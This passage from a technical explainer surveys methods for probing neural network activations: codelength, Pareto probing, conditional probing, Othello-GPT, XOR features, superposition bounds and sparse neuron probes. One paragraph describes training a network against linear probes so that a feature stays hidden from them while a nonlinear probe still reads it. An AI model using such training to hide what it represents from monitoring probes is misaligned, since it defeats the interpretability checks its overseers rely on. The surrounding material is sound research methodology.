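1. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights, the training method and a division of the data into blocks.
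2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They retrain after each block until all the labels have gone across.

If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to S − 1.

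Here is an invented case with 80 yes/no labels. Two probes end up equally good, but one finds the pattern much earlier.

| Labels | Early learner's probability for the right label | Bits | Late learner's probability for the right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | no probe yet | 10.0 | no probe yet | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
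| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

A probe needs many examples to memorize random tags, so their codelength is long. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. But the codelength was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Codelength also separated the trained ELMo from the partly randomized one more clearly than accuracy did. For the first layer, it was 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the partly randomized one.

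Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, sends the weights explicitly, using more bits for weights that must be exact than for weights that could take many values without harm. This deals with a problem in the previous section's count of sparse probes, where the number of bits needed for 16 weights depended on how precisely one specified them. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo.

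Barez and colleagues still recommend codelength for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Codelength depends on what the two parties agree on in advance, including the order of the data and, for the variational code, a prior distribution over the weights. A more serious limitation is that it counts what the probe learns from labels but not the operations built into the readout class. A probe that can multiply two weighted sums needs few examples to learn whether a and b agree, so its code is short even if the predictor never compared them.

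### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object to picking a single probe. They train many, plot the accuracy of each against its complexity, and keep those that no other probe beats on both counts, which form the Pareto frontier. They compare networks by the area under this frontier, which they call the hypervolume.

Suppose four probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91. The probe at 0.6 is excluded because the one at 0.3 is simpler and more accurate. The area is then 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.91, or about 0.79.

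For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size. For multilayer probes, they shuffle the labels and record how many of the shuffled labels the probe can fit on its training data. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of the same word can receive different labels, and the probe only has to memorize them.

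The choice of complexity measure and task can produce absurd results. When complexity was measured with the nuclear norm, vectors that only identify the word beat BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, noting that looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data already labels 86% of English words correctly. When they switched to recovering a sentence's whole grammatical tree, BERT's area for English was 0.57, against 0.32 for the word-identity vectors. They also acknowledge that how to measure a probe's complexity remains an open problem.

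### Usable information and conditional probing

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* starts with descriptions of two different primes, an example from Aaronson (2013). The first is 2ᵏ − 1, for a given k that makes it prime, and the second is "the next prime after 2ᵏ − 1". Each description picks out exactly one number. Anyone can quickly write out the digits of the first prime, but nobody knows an efficient method that is guaranteed to find the second. Intuitively, we know the first prime but not the second, because we would still have to work out the second.

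Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ignores the work. It assigns both descriptions the same value, and it can never be higher for a network's activations than for the network's input. Usable information counts only what a chosen readout class V can extract. Let R be the activations and Y the label. The uncertainty that remains is the average cost in bits of the best probe in the class:

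H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of log₂(1/p(Y | R)) over probes in V

Usable information is the reduction from the cost without the activations:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

In the agreement example, yes and no are equally common, so encoding the label without the activations takes 1 bit. The best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits for the linear class. A quadratic probe can approach certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit for the quadratic class. Both figures are correct, but we can't tell from either whether the predictor made the comparison.

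*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a related result by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), who split a probe's average cost into three parts:

cost = uncertainty of the label − mutual information + the probe's own error

A high bit count can therefore mean that the activations lack the information or that the probe uses it badly. The second happened in *Cosine Misleads*. At the position where selectivity exceeded 25 points for all five versions of its model, the estimated information was zero for three of them. The probes for those three often chose the right letter, but the probabilities they assigned were so poor that ignoring the activations would have taken fewer bits. Such estimates are lower bounds, so a zero is weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

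Hewitt's main proposal, from a 2021 paper with Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning, concerns how to compare activations with a baseline B, such as the word vectors at the input. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from that of the activations. Conditional probing gives the probe both and subtracts the baseline's score from that:

gain = performance on (R and B together) − performance on B

Hewitt illustrates the difference with four words to tag, two of which are "record", once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe that sees only the word must give both occurrences of "record" the same tag, so its accuracy is 75%. If the activations encode the tag only when it is not the word's usual one, a probe on the activations alone gets 25%, and subtracting the baseline's 75% gives −50 points. A probe on both the word and the activations gets 100%, a gain of 25 points over the baseline, which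 is the part that depends on context.

Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity may explain why ELMo's first layer does better than its second in part-of-speech tagging. With the input layer as the method's baseline, the first layer's advantage shrank by about half, so word identity explains much of the advantage but not all of it.

The gain is only as informative as the baseline, B. If B leaves out a fact that the activations contain, the probe can combine that fact with B to work out the answer, and we would wrongly conclude that the activations stored the answer itself.

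### How boosted trees rebuilt a removed fact

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, discussed in the first section, encountered a problem that a control for memorization would have missed. To isolate what its networks encode about molecular shape, the study summarized the composition of each of 2,000 molecules in six numbers (the shares of five elements and the number of atoms). It then used linear regression to predict every activation from these numbers and kept only the residuals.

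The author checked the removal using average atomic mass. Because this is a weighted sum of the element shares, the regression should have left no linear trace of it. Ridge regression found none, as expected, but boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, still predicted it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. The author scored the probes on molecules outside their training data, so memorized labels can't explain the result.

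For example, suppose composition is a single number z that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and one activation is z³. The best linear prediction of that activation is 3.4z.

| z | Activation z³ | Linear prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −6.8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The residuals have zero correlation with z, so a linear probe gets nothing from them. But the four residuals all differ, so a tree that splits them at −1.8, 0 and 1.8 recovers z perfectly. Real activations have many dimensions that depend on composition in different nonlinear ways, and the trees can combine the partial information in each.

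The check worked because its target was something the procedure was supposed to have removed. Anyone who plans to use a nonlinear probe on activations after removing something from them should run this test with the same probe. This applies even when the main target is something else, because the probe can rebuild the removed fact and use it as a clue.

The study also avoids this problem with a check that used 38,784 pairs of molecules with the same chemical formula but different structures. It trained a linear classifier to predict which molecule in each pair had the larger gap between certain energy levels. Because the two molecules have the same composition, a probe couldn't pick the right one by reconstructing composition, even perfectly. Using the residuals, the classifier was right 66.5% to 94.6% of the time, depending on the network.

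### Memorized labels and real inference

Suppose one probe has memorized a label for each word, while a second, quadratic probe reads a and b from the activations and compares them itself. The controls give very different results for the two.

| Control | Memorized word labels | The probe's own comparison of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | Detects the capacity: control accuracy is high | Misses it: comparing facts doesn't help with random labels |
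| Test words absent from training | Detects them: accuracy collapses | Misses it: the comparison works on new words |
| Untrained network | Detects them if words remain recognizable | Misses it if a and b are not readable there |
| Raw input | Detects them if the input identifies the word | Detects it only if a and b are readable from the input |
| Codelength | Detects them: the code is long | Misses it: the rule is quick to learn |
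| Accuracy against complexity | Detects them if complexity means capacity to memorize | Misses it: a simple probe suffices |
| Conditional probing on a and b | Misses them unless the baseline also identifies the word | Detects it: the activations add nothing |

Hewitt and Liang may have found a case of a probe combining facts. Their hidden-layer probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in s, such as "Environmental Systems", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspected that the hidden layer detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately, then combined the two. Neither selectivity nor codelength would detect this, because the error doesn't involve memorizing particular words.

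Conditional probing can detect this kind of inference if the researcher lists the ingredients in advance and gives them to the probe as the baseline. If a quadratic probe can already compute the answer from a and b, adding the activations produces no gain, even when the predictor did compare the two facts. Repeating the test with a linear probe helps, because a gain then requires the activations to contain the comparison in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

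The same test can also detect computation by the predictor that a linear probe would miss. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three independent facts a, b and c are true. A quadratic probe given only the three facts gets 0 bits, because the answer requires a product of three terms. If the predictor has already computed the product ab and stored it as a direction, the probe can multiply it by c and get the full bit.

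## Checking that a linear probe is really missing something

A linear probe may fail because the labels describe the fact in terms the predictor doesn't use, because the fact is available only at another layer or token, or because there are too few examples to fit even a weighted sum. These causes are worth checking before training a more flexible probe, since a linear probe that succeeds after such a change leaves less doubt than a nonlinear probe does about whether the inference took place in the predictor or in the probe.

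### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of earlier ones. The training data didn't include the rules or any picture of the board. After the network had trained on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

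The legal moves depend on who owns each disc, so the study trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, which looked like good evidence that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

The study then tested whether the network used this information. It changed the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe output a different colour for one chosen square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing and extra moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

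In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" otherwise. Linear probes on the later layers then classified over 99% of squares correctly. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier edits had.

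The arithmetic is the same as in the agreement example. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m = c·t, which is +1 when the disc is "mine". If the network stores m and t as separate directions, the colour is c = m·t, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. The original error rate fits this explanation. The board holds about 34 discs on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square but was at chance on the colours of the discs would get about 17 of the 64 squares wrong, or 27%.

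Disc colour is still nonlinearly stored in the strict sense, since the activations determine it but no single weighted sum of them reveals it. However, the nonlinearity comes from the choice of labels, because the network linearly stores both whether a disc is "mine" and whose turn it is. The probe's hidden layer can convert "mine" into "black", so an edit that changes the probe's answer also changes "mine". A successful edit through a nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence about the storage format. Othello-GPT may still have other features that are stored nonlinearly.

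A researcher can check for this problem without guessing the network's terms exactly, by splitting the data on a second variable that might be involved. Splitting Othello-GPT's activations by whose turn it is makes t constant in each half, so a linear probe can read the colour there. If separate linear probes work in each half but a single one fails on all the data, the target is probably a product of the splitting variable and something the network stores linearly.

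Some targets need several weighted sums instead of one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are equally spaced around it, a linear fit to the day's number, from 1 to 7, explains only about 66% of the variance, because day 7 sits next to day 1. But a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear yes/no probes, one per day, can identify the day perfectly. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, though not along a single line.

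### One axis, two facts

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle about a network that predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, including whether it is a question or mentions food, a person or a country. A fixed text encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and the five-layer network predicts each feature from them with more than 95% accuracy. The task was to find the one feature that the second layer, which has 64 units, doesn't store linearly and that a linear probe therefore misses.

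The feature was "country". One solver's linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the other seven features but only 0.487 on country. A multilayer probe reached 0.987. The solver first checked whether the country label was a logical combination of two others, and the best of 63 combinations matched it only 51.2% of the time.

The solver then fitted a quadratic probe on the eight directions along which the activations varied most, and the probe reached 0.973. Most of its score came from a single axis close to the one for food (cosine similarity 0.87). A positive position on the food axis means the text mentions food, and a position close to zero means it mentions a country. The squared position alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

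Another solver described the same layer as storing the XOR of "country" and "food". The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose the position on the axis is p = 2f − f·c, where f ("food") and c ("country") are each +1 for yes and −1 for no.

| Food | Country | Position p | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +1 | 1 |
| yes | no | +3 | 3 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| no | no | −3 | 3 |

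The sign of p encodes food and its size encodes country. Among texts about food, a threshold at 2 separates the countries from the rest, so splitting the data works here as it does in Othello-GPT. When the second solver multiplied the country signal by the sign of the food feature, linear accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

Probing a different layer would have been even easier. Linear accuracy for "country" was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.96 at the third, so only someone who probed the second layer alone would have thought the network lacked the information. The second solver also flipped the network's output by editing the relevant coordinate in the second layer, which shows that later layers use that coordinate.

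The choice of which token to probe matters as much as the choice of layer. A model that processes text from left to right can't compute whether "Chicago is not in Mexico" is true before it reaches the last word, so no probe on an earlier token can recover the answer. Goodfire's single-token probes, described in the first section, missed answers that attention probes over many tokens could recover.

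BlueDot chose this network because it had such a feature, so the puzzle doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. But training against linear probes can produce one. The first solver trained a new network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read "country" from two reserved dimensions. On those dimensions, the linear probe fell to 0.519 while a multilayer probe still scored 0.974. The second solver tried to hide sentiment as a ring in a layer shared with all the other features, but a linear probe on the whole layer still read it with 0.93 accuracy.

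### XORs that a linear probe can read

A linear probe can also read combinations of features that seem to require a nonlinear probe. Marks tested this on LLaMA-2-13B with statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop. Linear probes could read who was speaking and whether the statement contained "not". They could also read the XOR of the two almost perfectly, although there is no obvious reason for a language model to compute it.

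The activations must therefore contain a third component:

h = a·u + b·v + ab·w + r

As in the agreement example, a and b are the two facts, and ab is −1 exactly when their XOR is true. Here, though, the network computed this product and the probe only read it.

One of several competing explanations is that the product could arise by accident when the facts pass through many nonlinear layers. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights. The two separate facts were still readable, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by getting three of the four combinations right. This counts against the idea that the architecture alone produces the XOR. However, a commenter found that small random networks did produce readable XORs if their inputs repeated each fact many times, so redundancy may matter.

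The product could also come from interference. If some attention heads help to carry both facts, the model may write feature a slightly differently when b is present, and a probe can pick up any systematic difference. Marks leaned towards another explanation, that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with a combination of a and b, and the probe adds them up. He wasn't satisfied with it, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few very clean ones. Others suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them. An XOR with the presence of "not" is a plausible candidate, since negation reverses whether a statement is true.

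Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations, and the finding isn't universal. A commenter who ran a similar test on another model, using product reviews, got above 90% accuracy on the separate facts but at most 75% on the XOR. Another group, using Pythia-70m, exceeded 75% on the XOR only at the last layer. A linear probe is therefore worth trying even on a target that seems to need a product of features, but it may not work.

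If it does work, the predictor has computed the combination, at least as a by-product, but later layers may still ignore it.

These extra directions can also make linear probes fail on new data. Suppose that u, v and w are at right angles and that b is always +1 in training. The part of the activations that varies with a is then a(u + w), so the probe learns the direction u + w. When b is −1, that part becomes a(u − w), and the score changes from a(|u|² + |w|²) to a(|u|² − |w|²). If w is as long as u, the score is zero for both classes. If w is half as long, the score shrinks by 40% but keeps its sign.

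Marks's results suggest that w is usually shorter. The separate facts lay along the directions in which the activations varied most, whereas their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards, ranked by variance. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones. A linear probe that fails on a new dataset may therefore need more varied training examples rather than a richer class of functions.

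### How many features a linear probe can read

If a network stores pairwise combinations as well as basic facts, it needs many more directions. A hundred facts have 4,950 pairs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how many dimensions it takes to store m features as directions when at most k of them are active at once. The activations are

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's value, between −1 and 1. A linear probe bᵢ has to recover zᵢ to within a tolerance ε, for every feature and every allowed input. The number of dimensions d that suffices depends on the decoder:

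- for linear decoding, d of order k² log m
- for nonlinear decoding, d of order k log(m/k)

The linear figure is nearly the best possible, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also proves that linear decoding requires d of at least order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Both kinds of decoding allow far more features than dimensions, but doubling the number of active features takes about four times as many dimensions under linear decoding and only about twice as many under nonlinear decoding.

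The k² comes from interference. A probe for feature i also picks up bᵢ·aⱼ from every other active feature j. In the worst case, k such errors all have the same sign, so each must stay below ε/k. The overlap between random directions in d dimensions shrinks like 1/√d, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

The proof of the lower limit shows that no arrangement avoids this. With too few dimensions, at least one probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input with only those features active makes the probe err by more than ε.

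The nonlinear decoder avoids the problem by working out all the features together. It searches for the set of feature values that reproduces h exactly and has the smallest sum of absolute values. A linear probe can't do this even with an added constant and an activation function, and the paper proves that these additions don't significantly increase the number of features it can read.

A nonlinear decoder can therefore succeed where linear probes fail, even though the network stores every feature as a direction. This is another reason not to infer nonlinear storage from a gap between linear and nonlinear probes. But the bounds concern all m features at once. A network can always store one important fact in its own dimension, so the bounds don't imply that a linear probe will miss any particular fact.

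A quadratic number of dimensions is also needed only if the probes must work for every possible combination of active features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers one fixed combination at a time, with random directions, and requires only that linear reading succeed with high probability. Order k log m dimensions are then enough, because most of the errors cancel.

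The difference is large at realistic sizes. With a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the worst-case construction needs about 103,000 dimensions, while Vompa's formula without noise gives about 3,060. Mistral-7B's residual stream has 4,096. Both estimates are sufficient sizes, not minimum ones, but they suggest that linear probes could read typical inputs well and still fail on unusual combinations of features. But features in real networks aren't random directions, and related ones often occur together.

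The theory also gives a reason to fit a probe instead of using the direction in which the network stores a feature. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.8, 0.6). A probe along (1, 0) reads the first feature's value plus 0.8 times the second's. The probe (1, −4/3) is perpendicular to the second direction, so it reads the first feature's value exactly. A poor result from the storage direction therefore doesn't show that every linear probe would fail.

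### Sample size and a fair comparison

Marks had only 3,000 statements for activations with 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could memorize its training labels. On the shuffled model, some of his probes scored well below 50% on held-out statements, probably because the full dataset was balanced. If statements about India happened to be true more often in the training set, they had to be false more often in the test set, and a probe that learned that pattern was wrong more often than right. More data, or a split that keeps related statements on the same side, is a better response to such scores than a more flexible probe.

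A linear probe can also score low because the data allow no higher score. Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to detect which of two demographic groups a text refers to in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. When every text contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models and all four kinds of bias (gender, race, religion and age). When only 30% of the texts had a marker and the rest had random labels, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

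These lower scores are close to the maximum. AUROC compares pairs of texts, and the chance that neither text in a pair has a marker is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The probe can only guess on those pairs. If it gets all the others right, its AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or 0.755. Hai and Li prove that under their model of the data no classifier, linear or not, can beat this limit. A researcher who saw 0.70 and concluded that the rest must be stored nonlinearly would be wrong.

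Their formulas also show that a null result can be weak evidence. To rule out chance at the 5% level, their test needs an AUROC of about 0.58 with 300 examples, half from each group, and about 0.63 with 100. Both thresholds include a correction because they found that cross-validation made scores vary more than the standard formula assumes. The choice of layer also mattered. In the two models where they scanned every layer with 30% of texts marked, the last layer was never the best, and choosing the best one gained 0.9 to 6.0 points.

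Hai and Li then compared linear probes with a kernel probe and a probe with one hidden layer. They used the same activations and cross-validation for all three, with 300 texts in each of 72 settings (six models, four kinds of bias and three proportions of marked texts).

| Probe | Median change in AUROC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings where the probe beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
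| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |
| One hidden layer | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

With this little data, the flexible probes lost more by fitting noise than they gained from being able to represent more functions. Three of the hidden-layer probe's four gains were on BERT, the model whose linear probes fell furthest below the theoretical maximum, and the largest was 0.035. Hai and Li recommend trying a nonlinear probe only where the linear one falls measurably short of that maximum.

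This is sensible advice for audits of a few hundred texts, but the experiment couldn't have found a large benefit from nonlinear probes. In a third of the settings, every text had a marker and linear probes detected the markers perfectly, which left almost no room for improvement. In the other settings, the random labels limited every probe. In the BlueDot network, where the linear probe was at chance on a layer of only 64 units, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised AUROC by 0.5.

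## Reading from a few neurons

If a linear probe on the residual stream still misses a fact after these checks, the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are a good place to look next, since the predictor may already have combined facts there. A k-sparse probe uses at most k of those neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for over 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most later work builds on their study.

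### The procedure

1. Run the predictor on labelled text and record the output of every neuron in one feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity.
2. Use the training data to choose k neurons.
3. Fit a new logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs probabilities, on those k neurons alone.
4. Score it on held-out text.
5. Repeat for other layers and other values of k, and plot the best layer's score against k.

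Gurnee and colleagues score probes by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of actual positives it detects. If F1 is high at k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature on this dataset, but if F1 keeps climbing as k increases, the information is spread over many neurons.

The result depends heavily on the negative examples. If the feature is "politician" and the negatives are random words, a neuron for people in general will do well. If the negatives are all names of other people, a neuron for anything political will do well. For features of a whole passage, such as its language, averaging each neuron's activation over the passage gives the probe a single vector, but a neuron that fires only on French nouns then looks the same as one that fires on all French text.

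### Choosing the neurons

A feed-forward block in the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 10²⁹ different sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Researchers use several shortcuts:

- **Difference of class means.** Subtract each neuron's average on negative examples from its average on positive ones and keep the neurons with the largest differences.
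- **Mutual information.** Estimate how many bits each neuron's output reveals about the label. This can favour a neuron with middling values on positives and extreme values on negatives, which a weighted sum can't use.
- **L1 weights.** Train a probe on all the neurons with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero, and keep the largest.
- **Adaptive thresholding.** Train on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on them, and continue with smaller and smaller k.

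The first two methods score each neuron separately, so they can miss a neuron that helps only in combination with others. Suppose one neuron outputs y + z and another outputs z, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and z is unrelated noise. The second neuron has the same average in both classes and carries no information about y by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives y exactly.

An exact search avoids this. The version in *Sparse Regression* (2019) treats the lowest achievable loss as a convex function of which inputs the probe may use. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so each set the search has tried gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The search picks the set with the lowest bound, computes its true loss, adds the new tangent (a "cutting plane"), and repeats until the bound meets the best loss found. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017)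 proves that for regression this finds the exact answer in finitely many steps. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) does the same for classification, and solved problems with tens of thousands of examples and inputs within minutes. On synthetic data, the search needed at most on the order of k·log(p − k) examples for p inputs at a fixed noise level. With fewer than it needed, it was slow and chose wrong inputs.

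Gurnee and colleagues had hundreds of features to test in many layers, so they ran the exact search only on the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and stopped it after 60 seconds. Even 50 neurons form about 537 million sets of eight, and the search often reached the time limit. Any guarantee therefore covers only those 50 neurons, and the search would have excluded the second neuron in the example above.

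| Way of choosing | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 4 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

These are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each. The difference of means is never more than 0.016 behind the best method and takes a fraction of the time, so it is a sensible default. The exact search falls slightly behind L1 at k = 8, probably because of the limits on neurons and time. Random neurons do surprisingly well, so a sparse probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score of the same number of random neurons.

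### A good ranking or a good classifier

Earlier studies usually ranked units with a probe and then tested the ranking with the same probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed why this is misleading. They used three rankings. The first came from the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues (2019) did. The second came from a probe by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020), which assumes that the units' values follow a Gaussian distribution and adds the most informative unit at each step. The third, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, used the difference between class means.

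They gave each ranking to both probes, along with reversed and random rankings, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate but less selective, which suggests that it was memorizing words. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same type of probe for all of them, as Gurnee and colleagues do when they refit a logistic regression on every chosen set.

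The units in Antverg and Belinkov's study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden states, which have no privileged basis. A direction spread evenly across all 768 has a weight of about 0.036 on each, so any ten coordinates account for 1.3% of its squared length. A sparse probe could fail on such a feature even when an ordinary linear probe reads it perfectly.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that keeps Llama 3.1 8B's verbs in agreement with their subjects when all other units are fixed at their average values. Sets of neurons taken after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the block's output. With a better way of scoring each unit's importance, about 200 neurons were enough. They chose units by their effect on the model's output instead of by probing, so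 this is independent evidence that the neuron coordinates are meaningful.

### Compound words and contexts

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security". The negative examples paired one of the two words with a different word. Many single neurons separated the two classes almost perfectly, but in a larger body of text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

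Adding the outputs of a few polysemantic neurons can identify one phrase. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and for a set of other phrases, and these other sets don't overlap. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

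Other neurons seemed to respond to a single broad context, such as French text or patent documents. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons, and some of them may do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove such a neuron has only one meaning, because a rare second trigger is very hard to rule out.

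In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed up on a neuron for German. They found neurons in later layers that continue common German phrases but activate only when the German neuron is active, so the model uses that neuron. They also found that many context neurons form early in training and later disappear.

Features became more concentrated on average as models grew. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but about as many for parts of speech and compound words. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. A feature can also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting, so a probe for capitals needs several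 neurons in the large model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) supports the general trend, finding that neurons in the lower half of the network responded to fewer different tokens in larger models. In the largest models, a substantial share of neurons had 95% of their activations on one to five tokens.

Not every feature was sparse. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, the score kept rising as they added neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected ending, not falsehood. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports neurons that encode truthfulness regardless of subject, and finds that suppressing them lowers scores on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since a neuron can matter for answering correctly without separating true statements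 from false ones by itself.

### Rare phrases and hallucination neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeated the two-word test on newer models with 1,500 phrases. The chosen neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text on which each neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the target phrase.

Both results can be true because the phrases are rare. Suppose a phrase ends at one token in 100,000, and a neuron fires more strongly on it than on 99% of other tokens. The AUROC is 0.99, but the neuron fires even more strongly on about 1,000 other tokens for each occurrence of the phrase. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block with a few active units from a large dictionary. They had a unit whose strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time. Neurons still matched or beat transcoders on a standard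 set of 113 probing tasks, which suggests that such tasks don't test for this problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, neurons found the right phrase 20.1% of the time.

Researchers also dispute whether the chosen neurons are special. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used L1 weights to pick neurons that predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In Mistral-7B, the chosen 0.035% of neurons gave 78.4% accuracy on trivia questions, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. The chosen neurons were more accurate in 23 of 24 such comparisons across six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the chosen neurons gave 43.1% accuracy and random neurons 50.6%.

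Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that very few neurons can be enough. Two to nine neurons out of 348,160 gave AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97, depending on the model and dataset. The test was easier because they kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

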